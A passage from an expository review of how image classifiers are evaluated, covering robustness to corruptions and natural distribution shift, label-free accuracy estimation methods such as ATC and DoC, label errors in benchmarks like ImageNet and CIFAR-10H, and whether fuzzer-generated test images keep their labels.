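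A model that makes fewer errors on clean images is not always better on corrupted ones. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error rate than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mean corruption error, or mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Its relative mCE is also lower, at 92.8. Training can also change mCE considerably. Adding images repainted in artistic styles to ResNet-50's training data lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3.

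Later test sets are designed to corrupt images more realistically. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes one, ImageNet-3DCC, that uses a scene's three-dimensional layout to add effects such as fog and blur.

### Accuracy on the line

Corrupted images are still copies of the original photographs. To learn how models do on new photographs, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on their original test sets against their accuracy on shifted ones. For most shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

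The relationship is closest to a straight line on a stretched scale. Because accuracy can't go above 100%, Miller and colleagues replace each accuracy with the number t for which Φ(t) equals that accuracy, where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier. An accuracy of 80% becomes 0.84, and 90% becomes 1.28.

They measure the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible, and ImageNet-V2 is a similar set for ImageNet. R² was 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 across 162 models that classify satellite images from later years. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Training for less time or on less data moved a model along the line but not off it.

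Fewer errors on the original test therefore usually mean fewer errors on the new one. This supports error counts as a measure of robustness much more than the results on adversarial accuracy do. But the line generally lies below the diagonal, so models still lose accuracy on the new data. Measuring that loss requires labeling enough of the new data to test a few models and fit the line.

### Effective robustness

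If one line fits nearly all models, higher accuracy on shifted data may mean only that a model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above or below the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from the original test

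They illustrate the problem with two models. On the shifted data, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on that data, but it loses 14 points instead of 5.

Calculating their effective robustness requires a line that predicts accuracy after the shift. If the shift lowers t by 0.33 for ordinary models, the first model's t should fall from 0.84 to 0.51, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%. The second model's t should fall from 1.28 to 0.95, or about 83%. The first model's actual accuracy is 5 points above its prediction, and the second's is 7 points below.

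Counting errors on the original test can't measure effective robustness, because the calculation subtracts the accuracy on shifted data that those errors predict. Effective robustness can also rise because a model has become worse on the original test. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues compute relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data after someone modifies a model to make it more robust.

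"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" compares 204 ImageNet models. It fits a line that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the original one, using only the 78 models with ordinary training and no added robustness measures. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy lies above this line. On ImageNet-V2, almost nothing raised effective robustness except training on much more data, and even that helped little. The best of the more accurate models was 2.1 points above the line, and one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

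Adversarially trained models show why the second measure matters. In one test, a model had to classify the hardest frame among neighbouring frames of a video. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning that they lost less accuracy than their clean accuracy predicted. But among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training.

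Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Among models not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues note that robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, was a better predictor than average robustness across all corruptions.

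They also tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of newly collected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary test scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on the ordinary test came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The curve bends at ResNet-50's accuracy because the images were selected using that model's errors. Similarly, a fuzzer's stored failures are hardest for the network that produced them.

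### When the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found several exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in small images of tissue and the shifted images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on images from the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. A new hospital that chose a model by its error count on the original hospitals' images could therefore get one that did no better than chance on its own slides.

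Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a much weaker relationship than fog or brightness did. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which the strength of the relationship depends on how the shift changes the variation in the data. Noise adds variation in directions where ordinary images hardly differ, and the original test doesn't measure how a model handles those directions.

A line may also fit only models with similar training. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife images. R² was 0.881 for the pretrained models and 0.536 for the others.

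Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with nuisance features that carry no useful information about the class, can be enough to make accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. They also prove that a linear model's error on shifted data must be large under certain conditions.

Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 variants of one transformer design on eight shifted datasets. Clean accuracy varied by an average of 1.39 percentage points within each family of variants, but accuracy on the shifted data varied by 3.80 points on average and by up to 11.85 points. The designs with the best clean accuracy for their size were generally not the best on shifted data.

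Ho and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy is not a very good indicator of accuracy under shift. Their result is compatible with a close linear relationship between the two over a wider range of accuracies, because small deviations from the line matter more when all the models have nearly the same clean accuracy. If two models have clean error rates of 40% and 20%, the one with fewer errors will probably also do better on new data, but it may not if the rates are 19% and 18%.

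### Shifts that grow gradually

Most of these datasets give one accuracy for each shift, although snow or fog can be light or heavy. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary the strength of each shift. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 shifts, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, they trained a small add-on to the generator. Increasing the add-on's weight makes the shift stronger while leaving the general layout of the picture much the same. They used the benchmark, which has about 192,000 images, to test more than 40 classifiers.

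An image generator can leave out the object it is supposed to draw, and a classifier would then be marked wrong on an image that doesn't show the labelled class. Dünkel and colleagues filtered the images automatically and then asked people to check a sample. This check suggested that about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

The ranking of the models changed with the kind of shift and its strength. On images in a painted style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs when the style was weak but more when it was strong. An average over all strengths would not show this reversal.

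The pattern seen with AlexNet and ResNet-50 also appeared between two modern networks. ConvNeXt-B had a lower corruption error than DeiT3-B (0.359 against 0.396, where AlexNet scores 1) but a higher relative corruption error (0.686 against 0.610). Averaged over all the shifts, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 93% on unshifted images to 79% at the greatest shift strength, while DeiT3-B's fell from 91% to 79%.

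Dünkel and colleagues also record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but many models failed abruptly at around the same strength with the cartoon style, perhaps because they switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class. An operator could use the failure points, but not a single error count, to decide when to stop relying on a model.

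Clean accuracy was still related to accuracy on the shifted images, but the slope of the fitted line varied between 0.5 and 2.5 depending on the shift and its strength. A line fitted to accuracies under light snow would therefore give poor predictions for a strong graffiti style.

### Accuracy and unfamiliar objects

In all the shifts above, the correct answer is one of the classes the model was trained on. A deployed model may also receive inputs that belong to none of these classes, and any class it predicts for them is wrong. The usual remedy is to use a score, such as the model's confidence, to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Earlier studies had found that more accurate models separated the two better.

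Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the idea on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images with different methods. They applied 21 detection scores to eight sets of unfamiliar images and measured the AUROC. Detection improved with clean accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection became slightly worse as accuracy increased, with a correlation of −0.082. Over all 56 networks, the correlation was 0.04.

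The decline above the baseline is small, and the rise below it depends heavily on adversarially trained networks, which have low clean accuracy. The safest conclusion is that a network's errors on clean data don't reliably predict how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that raise accuracy by blending images or softening labels, because these methods narrow the range of the logits and make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to distinguish.

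Their results also show that a rise in the number of low-confidence predictions could come from harder pictures of known objects or from unknown objects. Confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. GRAM, a score based on patterns in the network's internal features, had an AUROC of 0.897 in both comparisons. But it was no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images, which suggests that detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors need different scores.

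### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is its average confidence on that data. The estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the new data.

Difference of confidences (DoC) tries to correct for a model that was already miscalibrated. It starts from the accuracy on labelled validation data, which come from the same source as the training data, and in its simplest form subtracts the fall in average confidence:

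estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (average confidence on validation data − average confidence on new data)

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) turns a count of unsure inputs into an error estimate. It chooses the threshold τ so that

share of validation inputs with confidence below τ = error rate on the validation data

and then uses the share of new inputs below τ as the estimated error rate. Suppose the validation set has ten images:

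| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The model gets three of the ten wrong, so three predictions must fall below τ. Any value between 0.66 and 0.74 works, such as 0.70. ATC then counts the correct prediction at 0.66 as an error and the wrong one at 0.81 as correct, but these two mistakes cancel out because only the totals have to match.

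Now suppose the model gives ten new, unlabelled images confidences of 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.83, 0.76, 0.68, 0.62, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.37. Five of them are below 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. The average confidence is 0.71, which gives an estimated accuracy of 71%. On the validation images, the average confidence was 0.795 and the accuracy was 70%, so DoC estimates an accuracy of 70 − (79.5 − 71) = 61.5%. The three methods give different estimates from the same outputs, and labels would be needed to tell which is closest.

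Temperature has little effect on ATC's estimate, although it can make a low-confidence count almost anything. If a developer raises the temperature, the validation confidences and the new ones both fall, and so does τ. With two classes, the estimate doesn't change, because temperature preserves the order of the confidences. With more classes, the order can change a little, so the estimate can too. Average confidence and DoC do depend on the temperature.

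No method of this kind can work for every shift. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, for instance, the correct labels may change while the new images and the model's outputs stay the same. The accuracy would then change without any change in the estimate. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about how errors and confidence change together.

### Calibration under shift

The assumption behind average confidence often fails. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of calibration on shifted data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, whichever method was used to estimate uncertainty. A temperature chosen on ordinary validation data improved calibration there, but the model did not stay calibrated under strong shifts. Combining the predictions of several separately trained networks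 usually worked best.

The newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested tend to be underconfident on clean images, so a moderate loss of accuracy could narrow the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. A severe loss can still leave a large gap, as it did in Kalita and Singh's tests on noisy images.

### Ten methods on 29 shifted datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Four of the datasets contain synthetic corruptions. The others include new photographs of the same classes, sketches and paintings, images with unusual backgrounds, images from new camera locations, tissue images from another hospital, and two collections of text.

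For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the Spearman rank correlation between each method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. The correlation depends only on the models' order, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1.

Four of the methods, ATC, DoC, confidence optimal transport (COT) and COTT, use confidence or class probabilities in a way close to the definitions above. COT measures how far the predicted probabilities on the new data would have to move to match the class proportions in the validation data, and COTT is a version of COT with a threshold. The table gives the four methods' correlations for 11 of the datasets and a summary of all 29.

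| Dataset | What changes | ATC | DoC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | Synthetic corruption | 0.933 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.357 | 0.986 |
| CINIC-10 | Another source of photographs | 0.706 | −0.075 | 0.423 | 0.728 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.190 | 0.618 |
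| RxRx1 | Laboratory batches of cell images | 0.983 | −0.738 | 0.885 | 0.979 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | 0.796 | 0.668 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | −0.095 | −0.690 | 0.743 | 0.737 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds shown on land | 0.219 | 0.825 | −0.960 | −0.883 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.392 | 0.369 | −0.922 | −0.825 |
| CheXpert | One group of ill patients | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.786 | −0.853 |
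| Average of all 29 | | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Datasets above 0.7 | | 19 | 5 | 7 | 18 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. Across the ten methods, 24 of the 40 results on corrupted datasets were above 0.7, compared with 78 of the 248 results on the other datasets. However, nine methods were effective on NICO++, in which the backgrounds of real photographs change, while only four were effective on ImageNet-C and two on a smaller version of it. Yu and colleagues used only the most severe corruptions of both versions.

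ATC did well overall despite being one of the simplest methods. The method that came closest to it was Agreement, which was effective on 20 datasets and had an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement builds on *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which reports that when models' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other lie on nearly the same line. These rates can be measured without labels, so the line can be located without labelling the new data. The method should fail where accuracies don't follow a line, and its correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17, the main exception that Miller and colleagues found.

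Another method, neighbourhood invariance, measures how often a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered, so it is close to an average of label stability. It ranked models better than ATC on 11 of the 27 image datasets, including ImageNet-A, where it scored 0.818 against ATC's 0.503. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, its correlations were −0.513 and −0.786. Average stability over a dataset can therefore provide information that confidence misses, but users can't tell in advance whether it will help.

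The ten methods do not include the obvious alternative, ranking the models by validation accuracy. Where accuracy on the new data is close to a linear function of validation accuracy, that ranking would be nearly perfect. ATC uses the validation error rate to set its threshold, so on a dataset such as ImageNet-V2 some of its success may come from that error rate and not from confidence on the new images. On ImageNet-Vid, ATC's correlation was slightly negative, although Taori and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well (r² of 0.95) for standard models on a closely related set of video frames.

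### Why the confidence-based methods fail

On Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the test set consists of a group for which a cue points to the wrong answer. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training photographs are women. Models learn to associate blond hair with female faces and tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Their confidence on these errors doesn't fall below ATC's threshold, so the estimated error rate stays low while the true rate rises.

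Yu and colleagues repeated the test one class at a time on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to check that the misleading cue was responsible rather than the narrowness of the group. Each class was again a narrow group, but had no strong misleading cue pointing to another answer. ATC's correlations ranged from 0.737 to 0.878, and DoC's from 0.671 to 0.829.

COT and COTT failed for another reason. Both assume that the class proportions stay about the same, but every man in the CelebA test group is blond, while most people in the validation data are not. A perfect model would predict "blond" every time, and COT would estimate a high error rate for it because its predictions differ so much from the validation data. A worse model that labels many of the men "not blond" would get a lower estimate, which explains why the correlations are close to −1.

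DoC's failures may be partly due to how the benchmark computes its score. Yu and colleagues describe the score as the difference in average confidence alone, without the validation accuracy. It therefore ranks models by their estimated loss of accuracy rather than by the accuracy they still have. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than AlexNet on ImageNet-C but was still much more accurate. If the better models also lost more on RxRx1, that would explain why DoC ranked the models there in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy. ATC, which estimates the remaining accuracy, had a correlation of 0.983 on the same data.

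Poor calibration alone doesn't explain the results. Yu and colleagues measured the calibration of models on ImageNet, on ImageNet-R (cartoons, toys and other renditions) and on RxRx1. Calibration was much worse on both shifted sets than on ImageNet, and worst on RxRx1. Yet Agreement, which in theory depends on calibration, ranked models better on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R (0.979 against 0.926), as did ATC (0.983 against 0.742). Models can be far too confident on every image and still be ranked correctly, provided that they are all overconfident by a similar amount.

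On PACS, ATC also ranked models more accurately when they were pretrained on unlabelled or captioned images than when they were pretrained on images with class labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that the first two kinds of pretraining make models less overconfident.

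## Human checks of labels and ambiguous inputs

These comparisons measure accuracy against recorded labels, usually one for each input. Some of those labels are wrong, which distorts the error count. Some images also have no single right answer, and low confidence can be the correct response to them.

### Finding wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They could not check millions of labels by hand, so they used a classifier to find suspicious ones. After estimating how many labels were wrong, they flagged that number of examples, starting with the lowest values of

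margin = probability of the recorded label − largest probability of any other class

A strongly negative margin means the classifier is confident in a label other than the recorded one. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. They chose the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three workers chose the recorded label, the example counted as mislabelled. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors.

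The share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets. It was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.90% for the IMDB film reviews, 5.83% for ImageNet and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. These are minimum figures because the workers checked only flagged examples. Experts who reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images judged 16% of them mislabelled, which would bring the total for ImageNet close to 20%.

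That total depends on what counts as an error. More than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were images that fit both the recorded label and another one. Excluding all such images lowers the estimate for ImageNet to about 9%.

### What wrong labels do to an error count

If 3% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 images are wrong, a model that classifies every image correctly will have a measured error rate of 3%, because its predictions differ from the 300 wrong labels. Any model with a lower measured error rate must match some of the wrong labels.

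Suppose two models, E and F, are strong but imperfect. For each of the 300 mislabelled images, each model predicts either the assigned wrong label or the correct one.

| | Errors on the 9,700 correctly labelled images | Wrong labels repeated | Measured errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 250 | 90 | 250 + 210 = 460 | 250 + 90 = 340 |
| Model F | 270 | 120 | 270 + 180 = 450 | 270 + 120 = 390 |

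Model F seems 0.1 percentage points better but is 0.5 points worse. A difference this small between two models may therefore reflect how often they repeat the labellers' mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues compared the rankings of 34 ImageNet models under the original and corrected labels. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set, but it almost reversed the ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers checking the labels agreed on a different one. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels.

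The method used to find these images may exaggerate the reversal. A ResNet-50 suggested alternative labels for ImageNet, and a label counted as correctable when the workers agreed with the suggestion. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second, and networks that make similar predictions.

When a model's error rate is lower than the share of wrong labels, the model must be repeating some of those labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. If the test set has the same share, a model that was always right would score about 89.5%, and a model that scores 98.8% must be repeating at least about 89% of the wrong labels, because it disagrees with only 1.2% of all labels. One possible reason is that about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model may have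 learned the same wrong label from the duplicate.

### Expert review of ImageNet mistakes

Another way to audit a test set is to start with a strong model's errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on a subset of about 18,000 ImageNet images. Experts had previously recorded all the acceptable labels they found for each image in this subset. The model's accuracy was 96.3% on the subset, compared with an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 89.5%.

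Five reviewers examined the images, looked up unfamiliar objects and discussed their disagreements. In one case, the model had classified a yellow car as a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, searched for taxis in that city and concluded that the model was right.

The reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 predictions, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was acceptable, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. Of the 378 remaining mistakes, 41% were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In most of the others, the model confused similar classes, such as two breeds of large white dog.

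The model's error rate was 10.5% with one label per image, 3.7% with several acceptable labels and 2.1% after the review. The model made major mistakes on about 0.9% of the images. However, a review that starts from a model's mistakes will mostly raise its score, because it misses predictions that counted as correct by matching a wrong label.

A full re-annotation avoids this bias. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to label the objects a viewer notices at once in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports similar figures for 625 of the classes, where about 40% of images had several labels and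 about 5% had no correct class.

With the new labels, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for multimodal language models but by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts any of an image's valid labels. The ImageNet classifiers may have gained less because they had learned the original labellers' habits and no longer got credit for repeating their mistakes.

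The new labels may also contain errors, because the annotators were not wildlife experts and saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them. An earlier test used difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own.

Images with several valid labels also affect measurements of distribution shift. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-V2 to its larger share of such images. That part of the loss does not reflect a weaker ability to recognise objects in the new photographs.

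### Images that every model gets wrong

If a model misclassifies an image, the image may be hard or its label may be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the labels from Volkov and colleagues to measure how often each explanation applies. A single ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the ImageNet validation images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers misclassified, 61% had wrong labels.

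Wrong labels accumulate because mislabelled images are more likely to remain:

share of wrong labels among the remaining images = share of wrong labels overall × (share of mislabelled images that remain / share of all images that remain)

Since 3.8% of all images remained, the formula implies that all 66 classifiers disagreed with the recorded label for about 21% of mislabelled images but only 1.7% of correctly labelled ones. Another 26% of the remaining images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object that none of the classifiers recognised, which is what someone collecting hard images would want.

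Label errors matter for benchmarks built from models' failures. Guo found that 32% of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. But correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy on these images by only about 1 percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking. ImageNet-A had fewer wrong labels, an estimated 10%, which is about the same as ImageNet itself. One likely reason is that people selected clear pictures of single objects from the images that models had failed on.

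### CIFAR-10H

For some images, people disagree about the class. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked 2,571 people to classify CIFAR-10 test images. They collected 511,400 judgments, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 images, and published them as CIFAR-10H. Most of the disagreement was over roughly 30% of the images. According to Guo, the most common vote matched the recorded label for all but 0.8% of the images. But some images are extremely unclear. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows one labeled "deer" on which the annotators did not agree at all.

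Peterson and colleagues compared people's votes with models' probabilities using the cross-entropy, which is low when the two match:

cross-entropy = −(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K)

Here q_k is the share of people who chose class k and p_k is the model's probability for it. Suppose 70% of people call an animal a deer and 30% call it a horse. A model that gives these classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 1.39. As with the blurry cats and dogs described earlier, the second model would do better on a low-confidence count with a threshold of 0.9, although the first matches people's judgments much better.

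Ordinary training did not produce human-like uncertainty. A VGG network's predictions had an average cross-entropy of 0.71 against the human votes. Further training on some of the test images with their ordinary labels reduced the cross-entropy to 0.54 on the other test images, and training on the human votes for the same images reduced it to 0.34. Networks trained on the votes also became much less confident in their wrong predictions but only slightly less confident in their correct ones.

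Training on human votes instead of ordinary labels had a small effect on adversarial accuracy. Under a simple one-step attack, it raised the accuracy of five of the eight networks. The biggest improvement was from 17% to 29%, but another network's accuracy fell from 22% to 19%. Under projected gradient descent, a strong attack, accuracy was 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human votes.

Human votes are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's confidence. The participants saw tiny pictures and had to answer quickly and accurately, so some disagreement may come from haste. A model might correctly use details that people overlook.

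### How many errors ambiguity explains

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used the same votes to test whether models fail mainly on ambiguous images. Their score for an image is

label uncertainty = 1 − share who chose the recorded label + largest share who chose another class

The deer in the example scores 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6 if its label is "deer". The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. For robust networks from RobustBench, misclassified images scored between 0.17 and 0.23 on average, compared with less than 0.1 for all images.

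Ambiguous images are therefore more likely to cause errors, but they account for few of them. When Zhang and Evans removed the 2% of test images with the highest scores, one robust network's clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its adversarial accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. By these figures, the removed images caused about 8% of the clean errors and 4% of the errors under attack. The Bayes error, which Zhang and Sun used to bound what any classifier can achieve, includes this kind of ambiguity, but most of this network's failures were on images that people found clearer.

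### Whether generated images keep their labels

Fuzzers and other test generators usually assume that an altered image keeps its original label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to check this assumption for five generators. An image counted as valid if people could recognise it as belonging to one of the task's classes. Riccio and Tonella also checked whether valid images still showed the original class, which was the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet.

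DeepXplore and DLFuzz change an image's pixels, and DLFuzz's changes are fainter. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of an image-generating network. DeepJanus changes the outline of a digit and redraws it. Every image in the study had changed the tested network's prediction, so each one would normally count as a failure.

Each cell gives the percentage of images that were valid, the percentage of valid images that kept their label, and the product of the two, which is the percentage of claimed failures that were genuine.

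| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 / 75 | 77 / 79 / 61 | 90 / 94 / 85 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 / 99 | 96 / 50 / 48 | 100 / 95 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 / 58 | 90 / 9 / 8 | 60 / 83 / 50 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 / 53 | 81 / 46 / 37 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 / 93 | 61 / 9 / 5 | – |

If each of the five generators produced 100 apparent failures on SVHN, about 61 of DeepXplore's would be genuine, compared with 8 of Sinvad's and 5 of DeepJanus's. An error count would rank all five equally. Most of Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers but no longer showed a 5, so the network's new label may have been correct.

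These percentages are rough. Two people judged each image, and images on which the two disagreed were discarded, including about a quarter to a third of the SVHN images. For ImageNet, each generator produced only 20 images, and the judges agreed on just ten of Sinvad's. The original SVHN photographs are also blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits. This could partly explain why half of the valid images from DLFuzz seemed to have lost their label even though DLFuzz made only slight changes.

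Invalid images may be a bigger problem when testing better networks. In an earlier human study, Riccio and Tonella found that images that fooled a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a low-quality one, probably because a generator has to change an image more to fool a better network. Failure counts that ignore validity would then understate the difference between the networks.

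### Constrained generators and validity filters

The results partly support the view that these failures come from careless generation. DLFuzz's faint changes left at least 96% of images valid on every dataset. Feature Perturbations keeps the generating network's internal values within the range seen in training, while Sinvad does not. This may explain why Feature Perturbations did much better on SVHN and ImageNet, although it did slightly worse on MNIST. DeepJanus worked well on MNIST, for which its developers had designed the digit outlines, but poorly when Riccio and Tonella applied the same method to SVHN.

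The evidence for automatic validity filters is weaker. The two filters in the study use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They reject images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, because these are probably unlike the training data. The filters matched human judgments about 78% of the time.

Most of the images were valid, so a filter that accepted everything would have agreed with people on about 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images. The better of the two filters agreed with them on only 83% and 76%. On MNIST, neither filter rejected any image that people had judged invalid, though both rejected many valid ones with slightly noisy backgrounds. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including those that people found meaningless. The filters also can't detect when an image's correct label has changed, since a 5 that has become a clear 6 is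 still a valid digit.

A program that recomputes the true label after every change solves both problems, at least for artificial data. Kindermans and Staats could do this for their curve drawings. They altered the numbers that generate each curve rather than the pixels, so every result was still a valid drawing. The most effective attack of this kind left the network's accuracy at 94.8%, compared with 12.86% under the pixel attack described earlier. The remaining errors tended to be on drawings that people would also find hard.

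Larger changes to the curves altered the true label more often, so a tester who kept the original labels would have counted many correct predictions as failures. No comparable program exists for photographs, so people still need to check at least a sample of the failures that testers report.
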